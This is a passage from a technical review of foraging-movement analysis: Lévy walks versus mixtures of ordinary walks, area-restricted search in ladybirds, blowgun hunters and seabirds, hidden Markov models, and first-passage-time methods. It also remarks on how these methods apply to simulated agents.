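Let $\delta$ be the walker's starting distance from the inner edge, divided by the radius of that edge. Caramês and colleagues show that as $\delta$ shrinks, efficiency grows as $\delta^{-1/2}$ for an exponent of 2 and more slowly for any other exponent. At a $\delta$ of one millionth, leaving out constant factors, efficiency is 1,000 for an exponent of 2 and about 63 for an exponent of 1.6 or 2.4. Efficiency also peaks at an exponent of 2 in their simulations in two and three dimensions.

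The two results are compatible, and the remaining disagreement is about biology. Caramês and colleagues regard this limit, in which the searcher restarts very close to food that reappears at once, as the most important case in practice, because animals may return to a patch that replenishes or that they did not exhaust. Levernier and colleagues object that minor changes to the searcher, such as a short memory, can shift the optimum. Their objection seems stronger when interpreting a measured path, because an observer rarely knows that the animal meets those conditions.

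Guinard and Korman (2020), in *Intermittent Inverse-Square Lévy Walks are Optimal for Finding Targets of All Sizes*, defend the exponent of 2 on different grounds. Their searcher starts at a random point in a bounded region of area $n$ and looks for a single target of unknown diameter $D$, which it can detect only when it pauses between steps. Even a searcher with unlimited memory needs time of order $n/D$. They proved that a walk with an exponent of 2 needs time of order at most $(n/D)\log^3 n$, whatever the target's size.

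Walks with other exponents are slow to find targets of some sizes. If we again leave out constant factors, a walk with an exponent of 2.5 takes at least 10 times the best possible time to find a target 100 units across. In an area of 100 million square units, a walk with an exponent of 1.5 takes at least 100 times the best possible time to find a target 1 unit across.

The advantage of an exponent of 2 over lower exponents depends on the searcher detecting targets poorly while it moves. When Guinard and Korman simulated a searcher that could also detect targets perfectly while moving, it did best with exponents close to 1, which give almost straight paths. An observer can therefore treat an exponent of 2 as a sign of efficient search only if they know how the searcher detects targets and what happens to targets after it detects them. For an artificial agent, the code of its environment usually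 contains this information.

### Mixtures of ordinary walks

In *How many animals really do the Lévy walk?* (2007), Benhamou warned that a Lévy pattern can emerge from more ordinary movement. A walker can produce one by switching between a walk with short steps and a walk with long ones. Suppose it draws nine steps in ten from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 metre, and the rest from one with a mean of 10 metres. At every length from 1 to 32 metres, the density of this mixture is within a factor of 1.5 of a power law with an exponent of 1.94. The difference becomes obvious only for longer steps, and at 64 metres the mixture's density is about a sixth of the power law's.

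Reynolds notes in *Mussels realize Weierstrassian Lévy walks as composite correlated random walks* that a composite walk closely matches a Lévy walk only when the step lengths in each mode and the rates of switching between modes are finely tuned. Some defenders of the Lévy hypothesis take this as a point in their favour. De Jager and colleagues suggested that an animal might approximate a Lévy walk by switching between simpler walks in response to an internal trigger. On that view, the mixture of exponentials that best fitted the mussel data describes how mussels carry out a Lévy-like search.

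What triggers a walker to switch between intensive and extensive search determines what information it uses. Nolting, Hinkelman and colleagues (2013), in *Composite random search strategies based on non-directional sensory cues*, simulated two kinds of forager. The first began searching intensively when it found food and stopped after a fixed time without finding more. The second searched intensively wherever a scent-like, non-directional cue was strong, and it was more efficient on every landscape tested. An animal that switches between these modes on an internal timer uses no information about its surroundings, yet all three rules can produce a mixture of short and long steps.

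Pooling steps from different individuals can produce the same mixture without any switching. For example, nine walkers might have exponentially distributed step lengths with a mean of 1 metre, and one might have exponentially distributed step lengths with a mean of 10 metres. If each walker contributes the same number of steps, the pooled distribution is exactly the one described above.

Petrovskii, Mashanova and Jansen (2011), in *Variation in individual walking behaviour creates the impression of a Lévy flight*, found this effect in black bean aphids. Individual aphids moved mostly like simple random walkers, but some moved much farther than others, so in the pooled data the aphids appeared to spread faster than simple random walkers would. Researchers often take such faster spread as a sign of a Lévy flight. Petrovskii and colleagues add that most species lack enough data to distinguish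 individual variation from a Lévy flight. This is less of a problem with artificial agents, because researchers can usually run each one long enough to fit its steps separately.

### Foragers that know where the food is

A forager that knows where all its food is can produce a Lévy-like path, so such a path does not prove that the search was blind. The clearest example is the model in *Scale-free foraging by primates emerges from their interaction with a complex environment* (Boyer, Ramos-Fernández and colleagues, 2006). The model scatters fruit trees at random over a square and draws their sizes from a power law. The forager knows the position and size of every tree and always goes straight to the unvisited tree with the lowest ratio of distance to size. It would travel 150 metres to a tree of size 30 (a ratio of 5) rather than 10 metres to a tree of size 1 (a ratio of 10).

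When tree sizes followed a power law with an exponent of 3, the forager's step lengths followed one with an exponent of about 2. The many short steps led to small trees nearby, and the few very long ones led to rare large trees. When the size exponent was above 4, large trees were so scarce that the forager nearly always went to the nearest unvisited tree, and the long steps largely disappeared.

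The forager's rule is deterministic, and only the layout of the trees is random. An observer who took the power law as proof of blind search would be wrong about every step. The step statistics stayed the same even when the researchers introduced an error of 65% into the forager's choices, so that it often missed the best tree.

Boyer and colleagues meant the model to explain the movements of spider monkeys in Yucatán, whose step lengths follow a power law with an exponent of about 2.2. They cite evidence that the monkeys travel in straight lines to fruiting trees as far as 1,500 metres away, which is probably too far for them to see. The model also matches how long the monkeys stay in a tree, if feeding time is proportional to the tree's size. It fits the forest less well, because tree sizes near the study site had an exponent of about 2.6, and in the model, exponents between 2 and 3 gave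 step lengths that departed noticeably from a power law.

Real foragers rarely know every tree. Boyer and Walsh (2010), in *Modeling the mobility of living organisms in heterogeneous landscapes*, simulated a forager that starts with no knowledge and remembers each tree it finds. At each move, it either heads for the best tree it knows or takes a random step. It is more likely to move at random when the known trees are small or distant. A forager that relied almost entirely on memory kept returning to the same few trees, while one that moved at random didn't use what it had learned.

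The most efficient forager mixed directed travel with blind exploration, and the distribution of its random steps made little difference to its success. Since a single path can contain both, classifying the whole path as one or the other may misclassify many of its steps.

Step lengths can also hide the effect of memory. Gautestad and Mysterud (2013), in *The Lévy flight foraging hypothesis*, simulated an animal that explores with power-law steps but sometimes returns to an earlier location. The shape of the recorded path depends on the average time between returns, divided by the time between recorded positions. If this ratio is large, most recorded steps include no return, and the path can look like a Lévy walk without memory. A small ratio means that returns shorten the recorded steps, which can make the path look like Brownian motion.

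An animal that returns to good places more often in rich habitat would appear to switch from Lévy to Brownian movement there. This could confound tests of whether animals make that switch where food is plentiful, so Gautestad and Mysterud recommend testing for memory first. They divide the map into grid cells and measure how the number of occupied cells grows as they add more recorded positions. An animal that keeps returning to familiar places reaches new cells more slowly than one that wanders without memory. Their analysis of about 50,000 hourly positions from 18 female red deer supported a model with both power-law exploration and memory.

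### Movement that starts inside the animal

A Lévy-like path could instead come from the animal's own nervous system, with little influence from its surroundings. Sims, Humphries and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal searching behaviour generated intrinsically by the central pattern generator for locomotion*, tested this in fruit fly larvae. They used genetically modified larvae in which warming to 33°C stops certain nerve cells from passing on signals. In one group, warming blocked the brain lobes and part of a neighbouring nerve centre. In another, it also blocked the nerves that sense the body and its contact with the surroundings. The larvae could still crawl and turn, because circuits farther down the body generate those movements.

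The researchers filmed the larvae for an hour in a dark arena and fitted several distributions to their steps. The larvae with both brain and sensory nerves blocked had an average exponent of 1.96. A Lévy-like path therefore does not require a brain that represents the location of food. Sims and colleagues go further and interpret the exponent as a sign that the circuits for crawling evolved to produce an efficient search.

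That interpretation is less secure than the basic finding. Intact larvae at 22°C whose steps fitted a truncated power law had exponents of about 1.5. If selection had tuned the movement to an exponent of 2, we might expect animals with working brains to come closer to it, although the difference in temperature complicates the comparison. The group with both brain and sensory nerves blocked was also small, and the analysis of how movements clustered used only six of its tracks. The researchers also defined turns as reversals along a single axis, which can make correlated random walks look like power laws.

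Kölzsch, Alzate and colleagues (2015) gave the defenders a different kind of evidence in *Experimental evidence for inherent Lévy search behaviour in foraging animals* by varying the food available to mud snails. They placed the snails in trays of mud and photographed them every 10 seconds for five hours. Some trays had no food, some had food everywhere, and the rest had food on a tenth of the surface, in regular, random or naturally patchy arrangements. If snails switched to local searching only when they found food, clusters of short, winding movements should have occurred only at food.

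In the trays with patches, 87% to 89% of the snails' clusters were away from food, and clusters also formed on bare mud. Their size and duration were similar in all five landscapes. The snails did react to food, since more than 90% of their encounters with it coincided with the start of a cluster, but food cannot have been the only trigger.

A mixture of three exponentials, not a Lévy walk, fitted the step lengths best in every landscape. Its shortest scale, 2 to 3 millimetres, was about the length of a snail, and none of its scales matched the distances between food patches. Kölzsch and colleagues therefore looked for evidence in the areas of the clusters. In their simulations, truncated Lévy walks produced cluster areas with a power-law distribution, while switching between ordinary walks produced a mixture of exponentials.

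This method can separate the two processes only by the quality of the fit, because the fitted exponents are nearly equal. Power laws fitted to the simulated clusters had exponents of 1.68 for the Lévy walks and 1.71 for the switching walks.

In the snail data, the best fit for clusters away from food was a truncated power law in the random and patchy landscapes and a mixture of exponentials in the regular landscape and on bare mud. Bare mud is the most direct test of an internal process, because there was no food to influence the snails' movement. The experiment is therefore good evidence that snails spontaneously switch between local and long-distance movement, but weaker evidence that they do so in a Lévy walk.

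### How sensing hides the original strategy

Even if an animal has an innate tendency to make Lévy walks, responding to what it senses may change its steps enough to hide that tendency. In *Sensing and decision-making in random search*, Hein and McKinley (2012) simulated a predator that stops, looks for prey nearby, counts the units of scent it detects, and then moves in a random direction. The scent does not indicate which way the prey is, and the predator does not remember earlier scents, but the latest count changes the length of its next step.

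If $\pi(l)$ is the predator's original distribution of step lengths and $h$ is the number of scent units it has just detected, its new distribution is

$$\pi(l \mid h) \propto P(h \mid l)\,\pi(l)$$

where $P(h \mid l)$ is the probability of detecting $h$ units when the nearest prey is at distance $l$. Suppose the predator detects nothing. At a distance where it would expect one unit on average, the chance of detecting none is 37%. At a closer distance where it would expect five units, the chance is 0.7%. The predator therefore becomes much less likely to take short steps, which would keep it in an area that probably contains no prey. If it detects five units, long steps become unlikely instead.

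Hein and McKinley gave this rule to two predators that originally drew their step lengths from very different distributions. One used a power law, and the other used the distribution of distances to the nearest prey, which has far fewer short steps. Once the predators used scent, their step lengths became much more alike, both when they detected no scent and when they detected five units of it. Their search times also fell sharply if scent carried farther than they could see.

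Similar step-length distributions in two agents are therefore weak evidence that they began with the same strategy. The result also shows that random directions do not imply blind search, since the predator picks every direction at random but uses information about its prey to decide how far to go.

### One task, two kinds of walk

The processes above differ in what the walker knows or how it is built. *Inverse square Lévy walk emerging universally in goal-oriented tasks* (Shinohara, Morita and colleagues, 2023) compares two agents with the same task and the same kind of data. Each agent sees points drawn one at a time from a cloud on a plane and has to estimate the cloud's centre. The agent's path is the sequence of its estimates, and a step is the distance between consecutive estimates. The paper compares the task to a predator working out the best place to hunt from remembered sightings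 of prey.

When a new point arrives, each of the two agents makes that point more probable under its model by a certain amount. It can do this by moving its estimate to any position on a ring around the point. One agent takes the shortest route, straight toward the point. The other splits the correction at random between two perpendicular axes, whose orientation it also picks at random each time.

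The random split causes occasional very long steps. Let $r$ be the distance from the estimate to the new point, $r_x$ the part of that distance along the first axis, $\beta$ the share of the correction assigned to that axis and $\alpha$ a small learning rate. For small $r$, the size of the movement along the axis is approximately

$$|\Delta x| \approx \beta\,\frac{\alpha}{2}\,\frac{r^2}{|r_x|}$$

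If the new point lies almost at right angles to the axis, $r_x$ is close to zero. Moving along the axis then barely brings the estimate closer to the point, so the formula gives a very large movement. With the same $r$ and $\beta$, reducing $r_x$ from 0.05 to 0.0005 makes the movement 100 times longer.

Because the axes have random orientations, the chance that $r_x$ is below some small value is proportional to that value. The chance of a step longer than $L$ is therefore proportional to $1/L$, so the step-length distribution has an exponent of 2. In the simulation, the agent with the random split had this exponent whether the points were drawn from a normal distribution or uniformly from a disc. For the agent that took the shortest route, step lengths were approximately exponential with the normal distribution, and neither exponential nor power-law with the disc.

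Both agents started away from the centre and reached it. Fitting their step lengths would have classified one as a Lévy walker and the other, with normally distributed data, as a Brownian walker. But the agents differed only in how they made each correction. Shinohara and colleagues suggest that Lévy walks may sometimes arise because an agent cannot find the shortest path, rather than because long steps offer any advantage.

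The word "goal-oriented" in their title could mislead, however. They measured the step lengths between updates 200,000 and 300,000, long after the estimates had settled near the centre. By then, new points no longer helped the agents locate the centre, and each correction mainly moved the estimate around it. The power law in these data therefore doesn't describe how the agents searched for the centre or reached it.

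## Detecting area-restricted search

Fitting a distribution to step lengths ignores what the walker found. This does not matter for a pure Lévy walker, whose steps do not depend on what it finds, but many animals change how they move when they find something. They slow down and turn more, which keeps them near the find, and later return to faster, straighter travel. Ecologists call the slow, winding movement area-restricted search.

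In *A guide to area-restricted search*, Dorfman, Hills and Scharf (2022) warn that this behaviour can produce step lengths that look identical to a Lévy walk's. To tell the two apart, an observer has to know when the animal found food and check whether its movement changed afterwards.

### Ladybirds and aphids

The standard example is a ladybird hunting aphids. In *Mechanism of the Switchover from Extensive to Area-Concentrated Search Behaviour*, Nakamuta (1985) compared a ladybird's path before and after it ate an aphid in a dish 30 centimetres across. Before the meal the path was fairly straight. Afterwards the ladybird slowed down and its path became more winding. Nakamuta measured winding as the distance walked in 15 seconds divided by the straight-line distance between the start and end points, so a ladybird that walks 12 centimetres and ends up 4 centimetres from where it started has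 a ratio of 3. The speed and the ratio soon returned to their earlier levels. In *Switchover in Searching Behavior of Coccinella septempunctata L* (1982), Nakamuta found that the change usually lasted no more than 70 seconds.

This behaviour helps a beetle find more aphids because aphids live in colonies. Suppose a plant has 1,000 leaves and 500 aphids, which live in colonies of 50 on 10 of the leaves. A beetle on a randomly chosen leaf has a 1% chance of finding any aphids, but one that has just eaten an aphid has 49 more on the same leaf. If the aphids were spread out one to a leaf, a beetle that had just eaten one would be on a leaf with no more aphids and should move on.

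Kareiva and Odell (1987) modeled area-restricted search in ladybirds whose rate of turning depended on how full they were. The model predicted that the beetles would gather in patches of prey, even though no beetle steered toward a patch. Ross, Pacheco-Cobos and Winterhalder (2018, *A general model of forager search*) found in simulations that foragers that adjusted their movement after encounters did better than Lévy walkers when prey was patchy.

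Area-restricted search loses its advantage if the searcher can sense targets from a distance, since it can then go straight to them. When targets are evenly spaced, leaving quickly after each find works better, because no other target is nearby. An agent that does this is responding to its finds as much as a ladybird that stays to search the same area, but a test for area-restricted search would miss that response.

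### Comparing movement before and after a find

The most direct test compares an animal's speed and turning before and after each time it finds something. Ross and Winterhalder's *Evidence for encounter-conditional, area-restricted search in a preliminary study* (2018) applied a version of this test to two Emberá-Chamí blowgun hunters in Colombia. Ross followed one hunter at a time through the rainforest with a GPS unit that logged a position every 10 seconds, and marked each encounter with prey, mainly birds and squirrels. The six hunts lasted 18.7 hours in total and produced 6,731 positions and 98 encounters.

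A step length in this study is the straight-line distance between positions 10 seconds apart, which averaged about 2.4 metres. Ross and Winterhalder scaled turning angles to run from 0 (straight on) to 1 (a complete reversal). Because a second encounter often came before the effect of the first had worn off, they modelled the separate contribution of every encounter in the previous 15 minutes. Let $E_t$ be 1 if the hunter encountered prey at time $t$ and 0 otherwise. The average turning angle $\mu_t$ and the average logarithm of the step length $\eta_t$ are

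$$\operatorname{logit}(\mu_t) = \psi_0 + \sum_{s=1}^{90}\psi_s E_{t-s}$$

$$\eta_t = \phi_0 + \sum_{s=1}^{90}\phi_s E_{t-s}$$

The logit function keeps $\mu_t$ between 0 and 1. Each unit of $s$ is a delay of 10 seconds, so $\psi_{18}$ is the effect on turning of an encounter three minutes earlier. If encounters make no difference, every $\psi_s$ and $\phi_s$ is zero. If the agent uses area-restricted search, $\psi_s$ should be positive (more turning) and $\phi_s$ should be negative (slower movement).

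The hunters turned more for about 11 minutes after an encounter and moved more slowly for about 9 minutes. In a simpler comparison, Ross and Winterhalder counted the 500 seconds after each encounter as time in a patch. Within patches, steps were about 1.5 metres shorter and turns about 14 degrees larger than elsewhere.

Slow, winding movement also made an encounter in the next 10 seconds more likely, so a correlation between slow movement and encounters would not show that encounters cause slowing. The model partly addresses this problem by relating movement only to earlier encounters. But a hunter might slow down on seeing a fruiting tree, meet prey there and then stay slow because of the tree. Adding the minutes before each encounter to the model would help reveal such cases.

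The hunters sometimes moved slowly for reasons other than searching for more prey. After a hit, a hunter may be looking for the fallen animal. Ross and Winterhalder checked for this by estimating separate effects for encounters with and without a hit, and the overall findings did not change. But that check does not cover stalking, when the hunters sat and waited for an animal to come into range or crept into position for a shot. Ross and Winterhalder report that the slow movement usually continued after the animal had died or escaped, which suggests that stalking does not explain all of it.

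They also conclude that the hunters did not make Lévy walks, because a power law fitted the step lengths badly and the turning angles were not uniform. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because recording a position every 10 seconds splits a long straight walk into many steps of ordinary length. The hunters' response to encounters is better evidence, although it comes from only two people, one of whom made five of the six hunts.

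### Inferring hidden states from movement alone

Observers often have no record of finds and must infer from the path when the animal was searching. They usually use a hidden Markov model, which assumes that the animal switches between a few unobserved states, each with its own distributions of step lengths and turning angles.

A two-state model might have a travel state with long steps and small turns, and a search state with short steps and turns in any direction. Step lengths often follow a gamma distribution, a family that includes the exponential. Turning angles $\theta$ often follow a von Mises distribution, a bell curve wrapped around a circle, with density proportional to $e^{\kappa\cos\theta}$. When $\kappa$ is 0, all turns are equally likely, and a larger $\kappa$ means straighter movement.

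A transition matrix gives the probability of moving from one state to another between steps. With travel in the first row and column and search in the second, it might be

$$\Gamma = \begin{pmatrix} 0.95 & 0.05 \\ 0.10 & 0.90 \end{pmatrix}$$

An animal in the travel state has a 5% chance of switching to search at the next step, and an animal in the search state has a 10% chance of switching back. Bouts of travel therefore last 20 steps on average and bouts of search last 10.

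Suppose that step lengths are exponential in both states, with a mean of 10 metres in travel and 2 metres in search, and that $\kappa$ is 2 in travel and 0 in search. An animal known to have been travelling turns 90 degrees and takes a 3-metre step. That combination is about 3.4 times as probable in the search state as in the travel state. But the transition matrix makes a switch at any one step unlikely, so the probability that the animal is now searching is only 15%. It rises to 43% after a second step like this and to 71% after a third.

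The observer does not know these numbers in advance, so a computer finds the values that make the whole track most probable, taking into account every possible sequence of states. It then works out the most likely state at each step, using both earlier and later steps.

Garriga, Palmer and colleagues (2015), in *Expectation-Maximization Binary Clustering for Behavioural Annotation*, object that such models depend on strong assumptions about the distributions within each state and about how the animal switches between states. Their alternative, EMbC, groups positions by speed and turning angle without using their order in time, although an optional step afterwards smooths the labels. It fits a bell-shaped cluster to each combination of low and high values, which gives four groups with suggested interpretations:

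| Speed | Turning | Suggested label |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Resting |
| Low | High | Intensive search |
| High | Low | Travelling |
| High | High | Extensive search |

EMbC keeps the centre of each cluster within its own low or high region, even if the clusters then fit the data less well. This makes the clusters easier to interpret, but Garriga and colleagues note that the right labels depend on the species and the variables used. Another alternative is the Bayesian method in the software package bayesmove. It cuts a track into segments, then groups similar segments into states.

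### False positives

These methods all classify movement, and a label such as "intensive search" is the observer's interpretation. Resting is one common source of error. In *Foraging Parameters Influencing the Detection and Interpretation of Area-Restricted Search Behaviour* (2013), Sommerfeld, Kato and colleagues fitted masked boobies, seabirds that dive for fish, with GPS loggers and sensors to record dives and body movements. They looked for search zones in 50 foraging trips using first-passage time, the time a bird takes to cross a circle around each point on its track.

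Sommerfeld and colleagues found 57 search zones. They classed 11 of these (19%) as false because the bird spent more than 70% of its time there sitting on the water. The exact rate depends on that cut-off, and one of the 11 contained 14 dives, so the bird was probably feeding there. But the birds made no dives in 10 of the 57 zones. The method also missed some feeding, since 35% of all dives were outside the zones.

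Small location errors can make resting look even more like search. If an animal sits still and its tag is off by a few metres in a different direction each time, the record shows short steps with large turns. EMbC would then tend to label the animal as searching intensively. Simulated agents rarely have this problem, but an agent that stands still has no turning angle, so the observer has to decide how to treat those moments.

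Obstacles and difficult ground also slow a walker and force it to turn. The blowgun hunters travelled quickly along ridges and stream beds, so some of the contrast between their fast and slow movement came from the terrain. In a simulated maze, an agent heading for a distant exit may make many turns in a small area because the corridors bend. Even on an open grid, an agent that can move only north, south, east or west has to follow a diagonal route as a staircase, turning 90 degrees at nearly every step.

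Eating can produce the pattern without any search rule. Avgar, Kuefler and Fryxell (2011), in *Linking Rates of Diffusion and Consumption in Relation to Resources*, modelled an animal that walks straight until it meets a food item, stops to eat it and then leaves in a random direction. The speed at which the animal spreads, given by its diffusion coefficient, is

$$D = \frac{v}{4r\rho\,(1 + 2r\rho v h)}$$

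where $v$ is walking speed, $r$ the distance at which the animal detects food, $\rho$ the density of food and $h$ the time it takes to handle one item. The product $2r\rho v h$ is the average number of items the animal would meet in the time it takes to handle one. If this number is 2, doubling the density of food reduces $D$ by 70%. Half of the original value disappears because food interrupts the animal's steps sooner, and the rest of the reduction comes from time spent eating.

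An observer could easily interpret this as a decision to stay where food is plentiful. In simulations with clumped food, the same animal made many very short steps within clumps and some very long ones between them. A two-state model would probably label the short steps as search and the long ones as travel, although the animal followed a single rule throughout.

Choosing the number of states is also a problem. Garriga and colleagues point out that ordinary clustering methods of this kind return as many clusters as the user asks for. Similarly, a hidden Markov model set up with two states will return two. Comparing models with AIC doesn't fully solve this. If an agent has one way of moving, but its step lengths have a longer tail than a gamma distribution allows, a second state can improve the fit by absorbing the longest steps.

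The transition matrix can help reveal spurious states. If its two rows are nearly the same, the current state barely predicts the next one, so the "states" only describe an unusual distribution of steps. Real bouts of search should persist for several steps. As with Lévy fits, an observer can also run the method on simulated agents, in this case agents with a single mode of movement, and count the false positives.

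### What the timing of finds rules out

Knowing when an animal found food removes some of these errors. Rest far from food and turns caused by obstacles in empty areas do not follow finds, so they should not produce a consistent change in movement after finds. The number of hidden states also no longer matters, because the finds, rather than a fitted model, define the periods the observer compares. Kölzsch and colleagues observed that mud snails switched to local movement even on bare mud. A two-state model could detect that switch but could not show whether food had caused it.

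The timing also helps distinguish area-restricted search from the movement of the animal in Avgar and colleagues' model, which pauses and changes direction at each item and then walks straight until the next one. Its response to a find ends when it sets off again, whereas the blowgun hunters kept turning more for about 11 minutes. The observer still has to account for later finds, as Ross and Winterhalder's equations do, because several finds in one clump could otherwise look like a long response to the first.

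Timing alone cannot separate the effects of finding food from those of eating it, or from those of terrain where food is common. Separating them requires an experiment in which the researcher controls the animal's encounters with food. In *Proximate cues for predator searching*, Biesinger and Haefner (2005) glued a live aphid to a wire, presented it to ladybird larvae, and took it away as soon as a larva touched it, so neither eating nor a fuller stomach could explain what the larva did next. The 144 larvae had gone without food for 0 to 24 hours, and they met an aphid at intervals of 10 seconds to 3 minutes.

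Larvae that met an aphid every 10 seconds turned by an average of 32 degrees per second. At longer intervals, the average was between 19 and 26 degrees per second. Time without food had no significant effect on turning, which conflicts with models in which fullness controls it. Neither factor significantly changed the larvae's speed, so a test that required both slower movement and more turning would have missed their response.

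Earlier experiments had found that hungry larvae searched for about 18 seconds after a single meal, compared with 10 for well-fed larvae. Biesinger and Haefner suggest that both findings can be right. If aphids are very common, both hungry and well-fed larvae meet another aphid before giving up, and if aphids are rare, neither does. Hunger matters only when encounters are between 10 and 18 seconds apart, which they estimate happens only at densities of about one to two aphids per square centimetre.

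An artificial agent's log normally records the exact step at which each reward arrives. The researcher can also deliver a reward in an empty, open part of the environment and remove the pause that follows it. If the agent still slows down and turns more, neither terrain nor handling time can be the reason.

### Would a reflex do the same?

An agent that passes such a test may still be following a fixed rule, such as "turn more for 50 steps after a reward, and otherwise go straight". To follow this rule, the agent needs only to register the reward and track how long ago it came. It doesn't need to represent a target's location or predict what staying nearby will achieve. Passing the test therefore shows that the agent is sensitive to reward, but not that it represents a goal.

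Dorfman and colleagues describe a simulation in which very simple rules of this kind evolved. Each forager had three parameters: its direction of movement before encountering prey, its direction afterwards and how long the change lasted. When prey was clumped, the foragers evolved more winding paths after finding it. When prey was abundant and randomly scattered, they evolved to travel nearly straight both before and after finding it. Single-celled organisms also show area-restricted search, so it doesn't require a nervous system.

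Nakamuta's experiments suggest that the ladybird's search is close to a reflex. Each beetle received one of several stimuli, and Nakamuta measured how long it then searched the surrounding area, a square 6 centimetres across:

| Stimulus | Average search time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| None | 2.1 |
| Touching an aphid | 5.3 |
| Touching a block of agar jelly | 5.4 |
| Biting an aphid | 12.9 |
| Eating agar coated with aphid fluid | 16.7 |
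| Eating an aphid | 19.8 |

Touching a plain block of jelly set off as much searching as touching an aphid. The winding movement also continued when there were no aphids left in the dish and no landmarks to steer by, so Nakamuta concluded that an internal programme generates it.

One reply is that this sensitivity is already a minimal form of goal-directedness. The beetles searched longest after the stimuli most like a meal, and animals presumably have the rule because it leads them to food. If goal-directedness is the degree to which the pursuit of an outcome explains behaviour, then the beetle has some, because food explains at least part of why it stays. On this view, there is no sharp line at which goals begin, and a reflex differs from a plan in how flexibly it serves an outcome.

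Some biological evidence links area-restricted search to goal-directed attention. Nematodes without working dopamine neurons cannot switch to local search, and bathing them in dopamine restores the ability. Related dopamine pathways influence attention and reward in mammals. Dorfman and colleagues cite a proposal that goal-directed attention in humans evolved from the older system for controlling search. Even if this proposal is correct, a worm could have the older system without the goals that came later.

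The reply seems acceptable as a definition, but it makes goal-directedness so easy to establish that it is of little use to someone monitoring an agent. That person wants to know whether the agent would still pursue the outcome if its usual behaviour stopped working. An agent following a fixed rule would not adapt in that way. One way to test this is to change the layout of the rewards. Dorfman and colleagues describe a virtual foraging task in which people searched locally when resources were clumped but not when they were randomly scattered. But inexperienced honeybees searched locally even when flowers were randomly scattered, which suggests an innate rule.

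Honeybees also search in a way that a rule triggered by rewards cannot explain. When researchers trained bees to visit a feeder and then removed it, the bees flew straight to where it had been and searched around the spot before giving up. Desert ants that miss the nest entrance on returning home similarly spiral around the place where it should be. Both searches begin because the animal has failed to find something at a remembered or estimated location. They are much better evidence that the animal represents a goal than searches that follow a find, but a test that measures only changes after a find would not detect them.

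## First-passage time and residence time

First-passage time is the time an animal takes to cross a circle centred on a point of its path. It depends only on positions and times, so it can also detect searches that do not follow a find, such as the honeybees' search for their missing feeder. A long first-passage time means that the animal moved slowly near that point, followed a winding path, or both. As *Fractal landscape method an alternative approach* points out, the method also estimates the size of the searched area, which measures of speed or turning alone do not.

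Kapota, Dolev and Saltz (2017), in *Inferring detailed space use from movement paths*, trace the term "first-passage time" to statistical physics, where it means the time a moving particle takes to first reach a given location. A physicist chooses that location beforehand, as an observer would choose a candidate goal, but an ecologist centres the circle on wherever the animal was. The ecological version therefore does not measure how quickly the animal reached a target.

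### From crossing times to a search scale

The ecologists Fauchald and Tveraa introduced the method in 2003. The observer draws a circle of radius $r$ around a point on the path, then follows the path forward and backward until it first leaves the circle in each direction. The time between those two exits is the first-passage time at that point.

The exits usually fall between recorded positions, so the observer assumes straight travel at constant speed from one position to the next. If an animal moving directly away from the centre is 4 metres from it at 12 seconds and 7 metres at 15 seconds, it left a circle of radius 5 metres at 13 seconds.

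The observer repeats this for every point on the path and takes the variance of the logarithms of the times. Writing $T_i(r)$ for the first-passage time at point $i$, this is

$$S(r) = \operatorname{Var}_i\left[\log T_i(r)\right]$$

Because of the logarithm, an animal that did everything at half speed would have the same variance. The last step is to plot $S(r)$ for many radii. Fauchald and Tveraa took the radius where the curve peaks as the scale of area-restricted search.

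Suppose an agent moves at speed 1 and the radius is 5. In straight transit, it crosses the circle's full width of 10 units in 10 units of time. In a search patch, its path winds so much that it takes 60. If 80% of the points are in transit and 20% are in the patch, the base-10 logarithms are 1 and 1.778, their mean is 1.156, and the variance is

$$0.8\,(1 - 1.156)^2 + 0.2\,(1.778 - 1.156)^2 \approx 0.097$$

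With a radius of 20, a straight crossing takes 40 units of time, and a crossing with 50 extra units spent in the patch takes 90. Even if the shares stayed at 80% and 20%, the variance would fall to 0.020. A very small circle contains only a short, nearly straight piece of the winding path, so the crossing times are again similar. The contrast is greatest when the circle is about as large as the searched area.

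The base of the logarithm doesn't affect the position of the peak. The example code in the documentation for adehabitatLT, a popular package for the statistical language R, uses natural logarithms. These make every variance 5.3 times as large as base-10 logarithms would, so the example's 0.097 becomes 0.51.

Fauchald, Tarroux, Tveraa and colleagues (2017), in *Spring phenology shapes the spatial foraging behavior of Antarctic petrels*, used first-passage times from four years of petrel tracks to identify foraging areas about 300 kilometres across, which moved or disappeared within 10 to 30 days. The petrels' main prey, Antarctic krill, lives in a patchy environment that changes as the sea ice melts.

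The share of animals with a search peak varies widely between studies. Einoder (2011) found a peak in 46% of short-tailed shearwaters on trips of one or two days, at an average scale of 14 kilometres. In *Scale-Dependent Habitat Use in a Long-Ranging Central Place Predator*, 22 of 26 yellow-nosed albatrosses had a peak, at an average scale of 130 kilometres. *At-sea distribution and scale-dependent foraging behaviour of petrels and albatrosses* reports area-restricted search in 91% of 122 birds from seven species. Seabirds probably search a lot, but the 91% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often birds that were not searching would produce a peak.

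### How a pause produces a peak

An agent that never searches can produce the same numbers as the one in the example. Suppose it travels in a straight line at speed 1 and stands still for 50 units of time after every 50 units of distance. At a radius of 5, a fifth of the circles along its path contain a pause and take 60 units of time to cross, while the rest take 10. The variance is again 0.097. The other radii give a curve with a clear peak:

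| Radius | Time without a pause | Time with a pause | Share of circles with a pause | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 52 | 4% | 0.077 |
| 2 | 4 | 54 | 8% | 0.094 |
| 3.5 | 7 | 57 | 14% | 0.100 |
| 5 | 10 | 60 | 20% | 0.097 |
| 10 | 20 | 70 | 40% | 0.071 |
| 20 | 40 | 90 | 80% | 0.020 |

An observer would report a search scale of about 3.5, although the agent never searched any area. The peak's position depends on how long the agent pauses. If each pause lasted 10 units of time instead of 50, the peak would move to a radius of about 1.1.

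Resting seabirds cause the same problem. *Environmentally driven sexual segregation in a marine top predator* notes that time on the water usually produces "search zones" less than 100 metres across, which add enough variance that they can hide a larger zone. The researchers removed the periods on the water before the analysis. Sommerfeld and colleagues could identify the false zones in their booby tracks only because the birds also carried sensors.

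An artificial agent's log records every pause, so an observer can delete the pauses and recalculate the curve. If the peak disappears, the pauses produced it. This check can also remove real evidence, because an agent might stop to look around.

### Sampling, location error and the ends of a record

A tag that records at equal time intervals produces more points where the animal moves slowly, so those places would count too heavily in the variance. Researchers therefore usually place new points at equal distances along the path before calculating anything. Sommerfeld and colleagues used a spacing of 100 metres for boobies. *Identifying foraging habitats of Baltic ringed seals using movement data* uses 1.2 kilometres, the average distance between the seals' recorded positions. The seal researchers also split each track wherever more than a day was missing, and dropped tracks with fewer than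 15 positions.

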